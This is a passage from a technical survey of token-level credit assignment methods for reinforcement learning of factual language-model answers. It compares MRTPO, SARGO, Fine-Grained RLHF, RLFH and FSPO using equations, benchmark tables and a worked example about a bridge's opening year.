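| Group average, as in GRPO | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 |
| PPO critic | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 |
| Numca | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Hista | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 |
| 2 completions | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 |
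| 3 completions | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 |

Hista was about as accurate as estimates from two completions per partial answer, and estimates from three completions were more accurate than every other method. The reference values can be off by about 0.1, so small differences mean little. In further tests, the critic's predictions clustered around the group average, as in the studies of flattened values.

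Numca would probably find the false year in the bridge answer, because every answer containing 1913 has failed, but it would have no basis for finding an error in the designer's name. Hista could in principle find either error. However, two texts that differ only in one date or name may have very similar representations, and Chen, Dong and colleagues did not test Hista on long factual answers.

Hista's training method also subtracts the estimated value from the final score, much as PPO does with λ = 1. It would therefore penalize the correct claim about the designer in the failed bridge answer even if its estimates were perfect. Adding Hista to DAPO raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.6 points across five Qwen2.5 base models.

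## MRTPO and SARGO, comparing token probabilities with and without evidence

A model that has the right opening year in its prompt should assign a wrong year a lower probability. Two methods from 2026, MRTPO and SARGO, use this effect to divide a verdict among the tokens of an answer. They keep the sampled answer fixed and run the policy over it twice, once with extra information in the prompt and once without. A token's share of the advantage depends on how much the model's prediction at that token changed between the two runs. This needs no critic, claim checker or further rollouts. In their own experiments, both methods did better than giving every token the same signal, but neither paper tested its method on long factual text, where changes in wording could distort the shares.

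### Two contexts for each reward

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* introduced MRTPO for training with several rewards at once. In its main task, the policy turns a question into a database query in SQL. Three checks each return 1 or 0, depending on whether the output has the right format, whether the query runs, and whether it gives the same result as a reference query. The researchers write out the information behind each check, which is the required format for the first, the database's error message for the second, and the reference query for the third.

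For each reward, MRTPO builds two prompts. One contains the information for every reward, and the other omits the information for the reward in question. The policy processes its finished answer after each prompt, giving two probability distributions for the next token at every position, p and p′. MRTPO measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between them:

$$q_t = \sqrt{\frac{D(p_t \,\|\, m_t) + D(p'_t \,\|\, m_t)}{2 \ln 2}}, \qquad m_t = \frac{p_t + p'_t}{2}$$

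Here D is the KL divergence. The distance is 0 if the information makes no difference and 1 if the two distributions have no token in common. The token's weight is

$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

where q̄ is the average distance over the answer. With β = 0.5, half of each advantage is spread evenly and half follows the distance. The weights average 1, so the total credit stays the same, and a cap stops the reallocated part from outweighing the even part across a batch.

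### Queries and tool calls

The main baseline was GDPO, which normalises the rewards separately before adding them but still gives every token the same advantage. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on six sets of database questions.

| Training | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.9 |
| GDPO | 71.6 |
| MRTPO | 73.2 |
| MRTPO, one set of weights for all rewards | 72.6 |
| MRTPO, weights shuffled within each answer | 71.0 |

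Randomly shuffling the weights among token positions removed the whole gain, so the gain depended on which tokens got the larger weights. With the 3B model, MRTPO's lead over GDPO was 1.3 points, less than the variation between GDPO's three runs.

MRTPO and GDPO had similar final results on tool calling, where a model must select a function and fill in its arguments, but MRTPO learned faster. After 10 training steps with the 1.5B model, 97% of answers had the required format under MRTPO, compared with 2% under GDPO. MRTPO's training steps took 10–20% longer.

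In the database task, 80% of a reward's distance fell on 26–29% of the tokens. With β = 0.5, those tokens would get about twice the uniform advantage on average, and the rest would get about 0.6 times the uniform advantage. This weighting is much coarser than singling out one wrong date. The selected columns often decide whether a query is right, but they accounted for only 10% of the distance for the result check, which was twice their share of the tokens.

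MRTPO's largest gains, 2.4 and 3.2 points, came on an instruction-following test after training with 5 to 13 rewards per prompt. The researchers argue that the method helps most when there are many rewards to separate. With a single factuality verdict, there is nothing to separate, and the second prompt has no added information. The comparison would then also measure any effect of one prompt having more text, which the paired design was meant to avoid.

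Token weights can also come from the reward model. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, estimated how the reward would respond to a small change in each token's probability. They gave larger weights to tokens where GRPO's update should raise the reward most. With Qwen3-14B-Base, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 37.4% with GRPO, 49.6% with the weights added, and 32.6% with the weights shuffled. The method added less than 10% to GPU time. It needs a reward model that can supply gradients and uses the same tokens as the policy, so it can't use a verifier that searches for documents and returns a 0. If the reward model hasn't learned when the bridge opened, its gradients could hardly direct blame to a wrong year. The experiments covered general preferences, not factual accuracy.

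### Why penalties need the opposite weights

MRTPO's distance is large whether the evidence supports a token or contradicts it. SARGO keeps the two cases apart. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, developed it for models that describe images, whose descriptions often mix real objects with invented ones. The "teacher" is the same policy with object labels and human captions added to its prompt. For each token, SARGO computes

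$$\rho_t = \frac{\text{probability with the evidence}}{\text{probability without it}}$$

It limits this ratio to between 1/3 and 3, then divides it by the geometric mean of the ratios over the answer. The result, u, is above 1 for tokens that the evidence supports more than average.

If the answer's advantage is positive, SARGO multiplies it by u, so supported tokens get more credit. If the advantage is negative, SARGO multiplies it by 1/u instead, because multiplying by u would penalize supported tokens the most and the invented objects the least.

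The reward also depends on how many real objects the description mentions and how well it is written, so an accurate description can still score below average. Penalising its least supported tokens would then target hallucination when the low score had another cause. SARGO applies the weights only when the overall advantage and a separate advantage for hallucination have the same sign, and otherwise treats all tokens equally.

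The researchers trained three models on 10,000 images. GRPO used the same reward as SARGO, so differences between the two come from the token weights and the rule for applying them. The first two measures are from AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. For the third, GPT-4o-mini checked individual sentences.

| Model and training | False objects, % | Real objects mentioned, % | Hallucinated sentences, % |
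|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 8.0 | 74.2 | 34.5 |
| GRPO | 7.2 | 71.5 | 25.2 |
| SARGO | 3.9 | 76.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 7.8 | 74.7 | 30.3 |
| GRPO | 6.3 | 74.2 | 25.8 |
| SARGO | 4.7 | 76.3 | 15.7 |
| Gemma3-4B, untrained | 6.8 | 68.7 | 24.8 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 69.5 | 19.7 |
| SARGO | 5.2 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

SARGO reduced false objects without dropping real ones. Without the reward's term for length and variety, false objects on the 4B model fell to 1.7%, but the descriptions became very short and coverage dropped to 58.0%.

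In ablations on the 4B model, the share of false objects on AMBER was 5.2% when only positive advantages were weighted, 5.1% when both signs were weighted without the agreement rule, and 3.9% with the full method. On Object HalBench, it was 10.3% with uniform weights, 6.9% when only negative advantages were weighted, and 5.8% with the full method. These results support weighting penalties by evidence. None of the ablations multiplied negative advantages by u, so only the argument above supports inverting the weights.

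Li and colleagues also tried adding a loss to GRPO that trains the policy to match the teacher's predictions. This raised the rate of false objects on the 4B model from 7.2% to 9.6%, which was worse than with no training. The evidence was more useful for dividing the verdict across the answer than as a second training target.

### The bridge answer with a reference page

Suppose the extra information is a page that gives all four facts about the bridge. After "19", the policy gives "31" a probability of 0.60 and "13" a probability of 0.40. With the page, these become 0.99 and 0.01. Suppose also that one token decides each of the other claims, that the page raises the right token to 0.99 there too, and that the probabilities of the other 56 tokens don't change. The next table shows the penalties when GRPO gives the failed answer an advantage of −1. The MRTPO column assumes that the other answers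 in the batch have the same pattern, so the cap applies.

| Token | GRPO | MRTPO | SARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer (true) | −1 | −2.4 | −0.95 |
| River (true) | −1 | −3.6 | −0.90 |
| "13" (false) | −1 | −7.8 | −2.95 |
| Length (true) | −1 | −2.4 | −0.95 |
| Each other token | −1 | −0.78 | −0.98 |

Both methods give the false year the largest penalty, but most of the total penalty still falls on the rest of the answer. MRTPO also increases the penalties on the three true facts, because the policy assigns them a higher probability with the page than without it. Together, these three facts receive a larger penalty than the false year.

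In MRTPO, the river's larger penalty does no harm on average. The distance at a token depends only on the text before it, so the correct river also gets about 3.6 times the usual credit in answers that pass. But this scales the signal and the noise equally, so detecting the designer's small positive credit would still take about 380 answers. MRTPO changes how fast the model learns the facts relative to the wording around them, which fits its gain in speed on tool calls.

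SARGO can improve the signal by raising the credit for a supported token in passing answers and lowering its penalty in failing ones. Before division by the standard deviation, the average credit for naming the right designer rises from +0.026 to about +0.047. That would cut the number of answers needed from 380 to about 115.

The same mechanism can reward phrasing. If an answer passes with probability p, a phrase with no effect on the verdict should receive zero credit on average. With SARGO's weights, ignoring the division by the geometric mean, it receives

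$$p(1-p)\left(\rho - \frac{1}{\rho}\right)$$

If the reference page happens to use the same phrase and doubles its probability, the phrase's average credit is about +0.37, roughly eight times the +0.047 for the true designer. MRTPO would make the updates to this phrase noisier but would not favour it on average.

### Missing evidence and changes of style

If the page doesn't mention the opening year, the probability of "13" may not change. A verifier that looks only for contradictions would then pass the answer, and both methods would reinforce the false year. If the verifier requires support instead, it would fail the answer. SARGO would then penalise the year about as much as any other token, while MRTPO would give it less than the uniform penalty and the correct river about seven times as much. If the page had the wrong year, SARGO would treat the correct year as contradicted.

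Style is a harder problem, because it can affect every answer. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested for this effect on 400 sampled answers to mathematics problems. It recomputed the token probabilities in each answer after two opposite prompts, one praising the solution as correct and the other condemning it as wrong. If the changes in probability reflected correctness, the two prompts should have shifted each token's probability in opposite directions. But among tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both prompts, 91–96% shifted in the same direction. The large changes were mostly in words such as "But", "So" and "Wait", while the probabilities of digits hardly changed.

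Those prompts contained no facts that could show where an error was, so the researchers repeated the test, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. Of the probabilities that changed noticeably with the correct solution, about 65% changed in the same direction with the incorrect one, and only about 20% in the opposite direction.

When He and colleagues let the direction of large changes in token probability override the verdict, training collapsed within about 30 updates, and the model repeated words such as "the" and "but". They also tested RLSD, an earlier method that, like SARGO, uses the verdict to set the direction of each update and the evidence to set its size. RLSD averaged 48.7% on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-1.7B and 69.3% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 49.0% and 71.2% for GRPO.

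Their method instead reduces the weight of tokens that are highly sensitive to praise or criticism by up to 20%, and it reached 53.7% and 73.3%. Slightly raising the weight of those tokens also beat GRPO, though by less, so the result doesn't prove that sensitive tokens deserve less credit.

Mathematics is probably a harder case for these comparisons than the bridge answer. Most digits in a calculation follow from the text before them, so adding a reference solution barely changes their probabilities. The year a bridge opened is hard to predict from the preceding words, so its probability should change a lot when the model is given a page that states it, though the page's phrasing would also affect the probabilities of the surrounding words.

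Comparing two pages that differ only in the year, 1931 or 1913, would cancel that effect. But someone would first have to extract the claim and find the right year, which is most of the work of checking claims separately.

For longer factual answers, the closest evidence comes from systems that write from retrieved documents. *CORTEX* (2026) finds unsupported tokens by comparing a model's internal representations with and without the documents, and it improved detection on two benchmarks with three models. It counts a token as supported if the documents strongly change its representation. A page that contradicts a false year written from memory could also cause a strong change, so the rule may not work for answers written without documents. The method also has to allow for true tokens whose representations change little because earlier words already carry the evidence. It doesn't train the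 model that wrote the answer.

*CTRL-RAG* (2026) uses the comparison in training. It measures how much less likely the whole answer becomes when the most important supporting document is removed, and bases a reward on that drop. Because the reward is one number for the entire answer, it doesn't identify which claim the document supported.

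## Fine-Grained RLHF and RLFH, sentence and statement rewards in PPO

If a verifier checks an answer piece by piece, training no longer has to infer which claim was false. Fine-Grained RLHF and RLFH, both from before 2025, are early methods for rewarding factual answers at the claim level. Both place a reward at the end of each sentence or statement and train with PPO. In both papers, this made answers more accurate than a single reward for the whole answer did. But PPO still computes advantages with a critic and GAE, which carry each claim's reward back to earlier claims. Rewarding claims separately also changes how much reward a model gets for writing more.

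### Human feedback on three kinds of error

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), researchers usually ask people which of several answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead asked people to mark errors. They built a dataset called QA-Feedback from ambiguous factual questions, each supplied with relevant Wikipedia passages. It has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. They fine-tuned a small model, T5-large, on 1,000 human-written answers, and crowd workers marked errors in its answers to the remaining training questions and the development questions.

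The workers looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, for facts that the passages contradicted or didn't support, and for missing information. They often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended. But two workers agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error for 92% of sentences, and on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent for 83% of sentence parts. The researchers therefore trained a separate reward model for each kind of error, each scoring a length of text that people could judge consistently.

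| Reward model | Text it scores | Output | Weight | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 | 69.6 |
| Factuality | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 | 77.8 |
| Completeness | Whole answer | A number | 0.3 | 70.9 |

The accuracy for completeness is the share of answer pairs the model ranked correctly. The factuality model is weaker than its accuracy figure makes it look, because 68% of its training sentences contained no error. On a similar mix, a model that approved every sentence would be 68% accurate.

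The reward for token t combines the three models:

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k R_k(j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here k is the kind of error, R_k(j) is the score for the j-th piece of text, T_j^k is the position of that piece's last token, and w_k is the weight. The factuality model adds 0.5 at the last token of a sentence it scores positively and subtracts 0.5 at the last token of one it scores negatively. The final term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

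### Comparison with a single preference reward

For comparison, the same workers ranked pairs of answers, and the researchers used these rankings to train a preference model that gives a single reward at the last token. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question to collect. The next table shows how the three reward models scored answers to the test questions.

| Training | Relevant parts, % | Factual sentences, % | Completeness score |
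|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human answers | 51.3 | 74.9 | −0.053 |
| All human answers | 50.8 | 75.6 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 answers, then preference reward | 48.2 | 78.1 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 answers, then Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.139 |

These scores are biased towards Fine-Grained RLHF, since it trained on the same reward models. However, human workers who checked answers to 200 test questions also found fewer factual errors in those from Fine-Grained RLHF. They judged its answers more complete than those from preference training in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred its answers on 61 questions (30.5%) and the others on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

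The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of placing rewards locally, because the preference model's reward was unreliable as well as coarse. The model picked the answer that people preferred only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A second experiment by Wu, Hu and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of reward placement alone. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. Both schemes give the same total reward apart from a constant, because the intermediate toxicity scores cancel, as in RUDDER. Toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also produced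 more fluent text. The researchers tuned λ and the drift penalty separately for each version, so placement may not explain the whole difference. Toxicity can also be detected from the text alone, which usually isn't possible for a factual error such as a false date.

In the question-answering task, the researchers then changed the relevance weight and kept the other two fixed.

| Relevance weight | Relevant parts, % | Factual sentences, % | Completeness score | Average length |
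|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7 | 76.0 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5 | 86.0 | 0.241 | 110 |

The share of factual sentences rose by 10 points although the weight on factuality never changed. A lower relevance weight lets the model copy more background from the passages, and copied sentences are rarely false. A true sentence with two irrelevant parts earns 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.3 at the highest relevance weight, −0.1 at the middle one and +0.1 at the lowest. Part of the gain in accuracy therefore came from adding copied background rather than correcting errors.

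### RLFH, with the policy as its own judge

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) replaced the human feedback with automatic checks in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), uses the policy as the judge. After writing an answer, the policy splits it into sentences and breaks each sentence into atomic statements of one fact each. RLFH discards sentences with no factual statement.

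For each remaining statement, the program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and the policy assigns a label by comparing the statement with them. "Vague" means that the passages don't settle the matter. The policy also rates how informative the statement is, from 1 for useless to 5 for a direct answer to the question. The truthfulness reward is

$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(k_{\text{truth}})\,\lvert g(k_{\text{info}})\rvert$$

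where f turns the label into a number, g does the same for the informativeness rating, and α is 1. An error in an important statement therefore costs more than one in a minor detail. The researchers chose different values of f for the two models they trained.

| Label | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Correct, but hedged | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Vague | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, but hedged | −2.0 | −1.5 |
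| Wrong | −2.2 | −1.7 |

For both models, hedging lowers the reward by 0.1 if the statement is right and raises it by 0.2 if it is wrong, so hedging increases the expected reward when the chance of being right is below two-thirds. The model should hedge about the bridge's opening year, which it gets right 60% of the time, but not about the other three facts. It is unclear how much RLFH rewarded hedging in practice, because the verification prompt that Wen and colleagues print has only the labels "Correct", "Vague" and "Wrong".

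Each sentence also earns an informativeness reward:

$$r_{\text{info}} = \beta \log\Big(\mu + \max\big(\epsilon,\ \textstyle\sum_i g(k^i_{\text{info}})\big)\Big)$$

The sum runs over the statements in the sentence, with β = 1.2, μ = 1 and ε = −0.9. The logarithm makes each additional statement in a sentence worth less than the one before.

The program then has to trace each statement back to the answer, although the policy has often reworded it. It matches the statement to its sentence by the longest sequence they share in the same order, allowing gaps, and locates the sentence in the answer by the longest unbroken match. The truthfulness reward goes on the token where the statement ends. If the answer says that the bridge "opened in 1913 and is 500 metres long", the policy would extract one statement about the year and another about the length, and the penalty for the year would fall on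 "13". Fine-Grained RLHF would instead put a single −0.5 at the end of the sentence.

### From a local reward to a local advantage

PPO trains on advantages, and a reward on one token also affects the advantages of the tokens before it. To show this in the bridge answer, suppose that each claim is its own sentence of 15 tokens. The verifier gives +1 at the end of the three true claims and −1 at the end of claim 3. If the critic predicts 0 at every token, each temporal-difference error equals the reward at that token, and GAE reduces to

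$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \lambda^{\,s-t}\, r_s$$

The next table shows the result for the token that states each fact and for the last token of each claim.

| Token | Reward | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, designer (true) | 0 | +1.04 | 0 |
| 15, end of claim 1 | +1 | +1.35 | +1 |
| 25, river (true) | 0 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 30, end of claim 2 | +1 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 40, year (false) | 0 | −0.42 | 0 |
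| 45, end of claim 3 | −1 | −0.54 | −1 |
| 55, length (true) | 0 | +0.77 | 0 |
| 60, end of claim 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

With λ = 0.95, the false year lowers the credit for both claims before it. If the year had been right, the credit for the river claim would have been +1.30 instead of +0.58, and the credit for the designer claim +1.38 instead of +1.04. In the same way, the reward for the true length carries back to the year and reduces its penalty from −0.77 to −0.42. At λ = 1, the year's −1 and the length's +1 would cancel, and the false year would get no penalty.

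Setting λ to 0 keeps any blame from reaching claims 1 and 2, but the year itself gets 0 because only the last token of each claim receives a signal. RLFH's mapping would avoid this problem when the false word ends the statement, but not when the statement continues after it.

A critic that always predicts 0 also understates the blame that true claims can receive. In training, the critic should at least learn the average reward for each claim, which is 0.80 for the river and 0.20 for the year. If it learned these averages but couldn't recognise a false year, the errors at the ends of the claims would be +0.1, +0.2, −1.2 and +0.1. With λ = 0.95, the year would get −0.89 and the true river −0.26. The whole −1.2 would fall on the year's token only if the critic recognised the false year as soon as the policy wrote it and λ were 0.

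The local rewards still help a great deal. With one verdict and a flat critic, the true length received a larger penalty than the false year. When each claim has its own reward, the year gets the largest penalty even though the critic can't detect the error, and later claims get no penalty for it.

Both papers set λ to 0.95. Wu, Hu and colleagues tried 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and found that 0.95 worked best with fine-grained rewards and 0.99 with the single preference reward. This makes sense because a single reward at the end fades more slowly at 0.99. Since 0.95 was the lowest value they tried, a lower one might have worked better still. They also trained the critic on the full sum of later rewards, without λ, a separation that VC-PPO's developers later recommended.

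### RLFH's results and the effect of placement

Wen and colleagues trained both models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. They tested on 256 other HotpotQA questions, 191 SQuADv2 questions and a set of biography prompts. They scored the answers with FActScore, which measures the share of an answer's atomic facts that a reference source supports, and used a larger Qwen model as the checker. To test the effect of reward placement, they kept the feedback the same but moved the rewards to the end of each sentence, or added them up at the end of the answer. The table gives FActScore in per cent.

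| Model and reward position | HotpotQA | SQuADv2 | Biographies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 63.4 | 81.3 | 46.7 | 63.8 |
| End of answer | 63.9 | 81.9 | 49.3 | 65.1 |
| End of sentence | 63.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 65.5 |
| End of statement | 65.1 | 83.0 | 52.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 65.3 | 77.7 | 48.7 | 63.9 |
| End of answer | 66.8 | 75.8 | 51.6 | 64.7 |
| End of sentence | 69.8 | 78.9 | 52.0 | 66.9 |
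| End of statement | 71.4 | 78.6 | 55.8 | 68.6 |

Statement rewards gave the highest average for both models. They improved on the untrained model by an average of 3.0 points for Qwen and 4.7 for Llama, compared with 1.3 and 0.8 when the whole reward came at the end. This is more direct evidence for placing rewards locally than the question-answering results of Fine-Grained RLHF, because the judge and its scores stayed the same.

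The size of the difference is less certain. Wen and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every run, including λ = 0.95, which favors local rewards over a reward at the end. They also report only one score per setting, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs.

Some of the improvement came from the models declining to answer more often. Qwen responded to 73% of the biography prompts before training and 59% after, and the score doesn't count refusals as errors. In the biographies it wrote, the average number of false facts fell from 23.1 to 15.5, and the number of correct facts fell from 20.9 to 17.5. Llama's response rate fell from 84% to 79%, but its biographies kept nearly all their correct facts, averaging 17.6 before training and 17.3 after. Supervised fine-tuning for factuality left only 5.7 correct facts per biography and raised Llama's average score to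 only 65.3%.

Having the policy judge its own answers made little difference to accuracy. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as judge instead left Qwen's average unchanged and lowered Llama's by 1.1 points. The choice of judge had a much larger effect on the amount of detail. When the untrained Qwen model judged Llama's answers, Llama averaged 67.9%, close to the 68.6% it reached as its own judge, but its biographies contained only 6.8 correct facts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could approve its own errors. The retrieved passages make such errors harder to approve, but the policy still judges which claims the passages support.

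### Easy true sentences and shorter answers

A reward for each claim can change which answers score best, whereas critics and Monte Carlo estimates only divide up the verdict on the whole answer. Under the all-or-nothing verdict, the model does better to leave out the doubtful year. With +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, a year that is right 60% of the time adds 0.2 on average, so the model gains by including it. Any further sentence with a 99% chance of being true adds 0.98 on average, even if the reader has no use for it.

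Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that simple rewards for partial progress are often biased and lead training to policies that are not the best for the real task. The sentence rewards for toxicity avoid this bias because they add up to the original reward, apart from a constant, but the +1 and −1 rewards for factual sentences don't add up to any verdict on the whole answer.

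Fine-Grained RLHF uses the relevance reward to prevent padding and the completeness reward to prevent answers that leave too much out. Wu, Hu and colleagues removed each reward in turn and measured the effect on the development questions.

| Rewards used | Relevant parts, % | Factual sentences, % | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.4 | 73.5 | 0.065 | 97 |
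| All three | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages. The share of factual sentences fell from 82.5% to 77.1%, but the answers were so much longer that the total factuality reward would have risen by almost half, assuming sentence length stayed the same. PPO maximises the total, so an answer with a lower share of factual sentences can still get a higher reward. Removing the completeness reward shortened the answers only slightly, so in this task the relevance reward did more to control length.

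RLFH has the opposite problem, because its penalties are much larger than its rewards. On truthfulness alone, a statement from Llama gets a positive reward on average only if it has at least a 92% chance of being right, so in the bridge example the model would do best to leave out both the year and the river. The informativeness reward counteracts this by adding 0.83 (using natural logarithms) for a sentence that contains one statement rated 4, for crucial information. That statement then needs only a greater than 57% chance of being right, which makes the year barely worth including.

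The sentence receives this 0.83 whether the statement is true or false. Qwen's smaller penalties lower the threshold to 40%, so a sentence that is more likely false than true can still have a positive average reward.

The logarithm limits padding only within a sentence. A second statement with a rating of 4 would add 0.49 for informativeness in the same sentence, but 0.83 in a new one. A true sentence that gives only a supplementary fact earns a total of 0.68 with Llama's settings and 0.16 with Qwen's. On HotpotQA, the number of correct facts per answer rose from 4.6 to 6.2 for Llama and fell from 9.1 to 7.3 for Qwen. This fits the difference in rewards, although the models may also have responded differently for other reasons.

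FActScore can't distinguish useful facts from padding. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five other factuality methods and looked for "filler claims", which are true but don't address the prompt. Among the models that wrote at length, 36% to 46% of biographies contained such claims. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 7 points, about as much as RLFH's average gains on FActScore. The untrained model's precision also fell by 7 points, so training wasn't the only source of filler. These reductions are upper limits, because human reviewers agreed with only 55% of the automatic decisions to exclude a claim.

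One of the five methods was the graded reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which already includes a relevance term. Amatya and colleagues trained with it for a tenth of the original number of steps. Answers with more filler claims still received higher rewards on average, because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term. A relevance term therefore helps only if it is large enough to cancel the reward for true but irrelevant claims.

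### What later methods kept and changed

Later work still splits an answer into claims, checks each against documents and traces the result back to tokens. The largest change is in training, where *BALTO* uses no critic and sets each token's advantage directly, so a penalty on the year can't carry back to the river through GAE. *BALTO* also narrows the penalty to the false words. In its GRPO experiments, fixed positive rewards modelled on RLFH's gave less faithful answers than rewards balanced against the penalties.

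Researchers remain concerned that models can make answers more accurate by making them shorter. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, argues for penalising invented content while reinforcing correct content in the same response. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses omission more directly. It rewards an answer for covering a checklist of facts that the starting model is known to express correctly, and a separate truthfulness model scores the answer's claims. The checklist is prepared before training, so easy truths that aren't on it earn no coverage credit. They can still raise the share of claims that are true, however, so the method doesn't completely remove the incentive to pad answers with them.

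## FSPO and FARCA, correcting the GRPO advantage by sentence and by fact

PPO can carry a penalty for a false year back to the true claims before it. FSPO and FARCA avoid this because they have no critic. In these studies, a model reasons in writing and then gives a short final answer. The verdict depends on the final answer, while a verifier checks the claims in the reasoning. Both methods start with GRPO's single advantage for the whole answer. FSPO then changes it on the tokens of each sentence the verifier has checked, and FARCA does the same for each fact. FSPO did worse than plain GRPO in several comparisons, while FARCA beat GRPO by a little over two points in its own tests.

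### Reversing the sign for a sentence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, proposed Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) after finding that models trained heavily in reasoning made more factual errors. On HaluEval-QA, where a model must tell a correct answer from an invented one, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 51.8%. Li and Ng read 200 cases that only V3 got right and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. A reward for the final answer reinforces such steps whenever the answer is right.

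Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, saw this happen during training, when GRPO made a 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answers more faithful to the source text but the reasoning behind them less faithful. To see whether this matters, they took false steps that had led to right answers and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them. The untrained model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions. The rate would be lower for typical questions, because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors from every five.

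FSPO splits the reasoning into sentences and has a verifier compare each one with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait" or "Aha". The reward for an answer with N sentences is

$$R = v + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

where v is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s_j is the score of sentence j. GRPO converts the rewards in a group into one advantage A per answer. FSPO then sets the advantage of each token in sentence j to

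$$\hat{A} = \begin{cases} s_j\,|A| & \text{if } s_j = +1 \text{ or } -1 \\ A & \text{if } s_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

The advantage is therefore always positive for a supported sentence and negative for a contradicted one, whatever the verdict, and only its size comes from the whole answer.

Suppose each claim about the bridge is one sentence, and the failed answer has an advantage of −1. FSPO changes the advantage to +1 for the sentences about the designer, the river and the length, and leaves it at −1 for all 15 tokens of the sentence about the year. In a passing answer with an advantage of +1, the sentence naming the right designer also gets +1. GRPO gives that sentence +1 in about half of answers and −1 in the rest, so FSPO removes most of the noise from its training signal.

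But FSPO depends heavily on the verifier. If the verifier mislabels the true claim about the designer as contradicted by the passages, FSPO gives that claim −1 even in an answer that passes.

### The argument from rare rewards

Li and Ng also give a theoretical reason for checking sentences. Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0. The simplest policy-gradient update is the reward times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. If G is the size of this gradient for a correct answer, then the update has

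$$\text{mean} = pG, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)\,G^2$$

They conclude that the variance is extremely high when correct answers are rare. This is true only relative to the mean, which is the sense their proof relies on. The variance itself is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p falls. The standard deviation divided by the mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This ratio is about 1 for the bridge question and about 4.8 for an answer with 30 claims that are each 90% reliable. In the second case, most sampled answers leave the policy unchanged and a few change it a lot. The calculation leaves out the group average that GRPO subtracts, so it describes the problem of rare success better than it describes GRPO.

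FSPO can learn from a group of wrong answers only if their average sentence scores differ. Otherwise A is zero, and FSPO's rule then makes every sentence's advantage zero too. This limits the FSPO paper's argument about a policy that always gives the same wrong answer. The paper says such a policy is stuck because every reward is zero, and that FSPO frees it by giving checked sentences nonzero advantages even in wrong answers.

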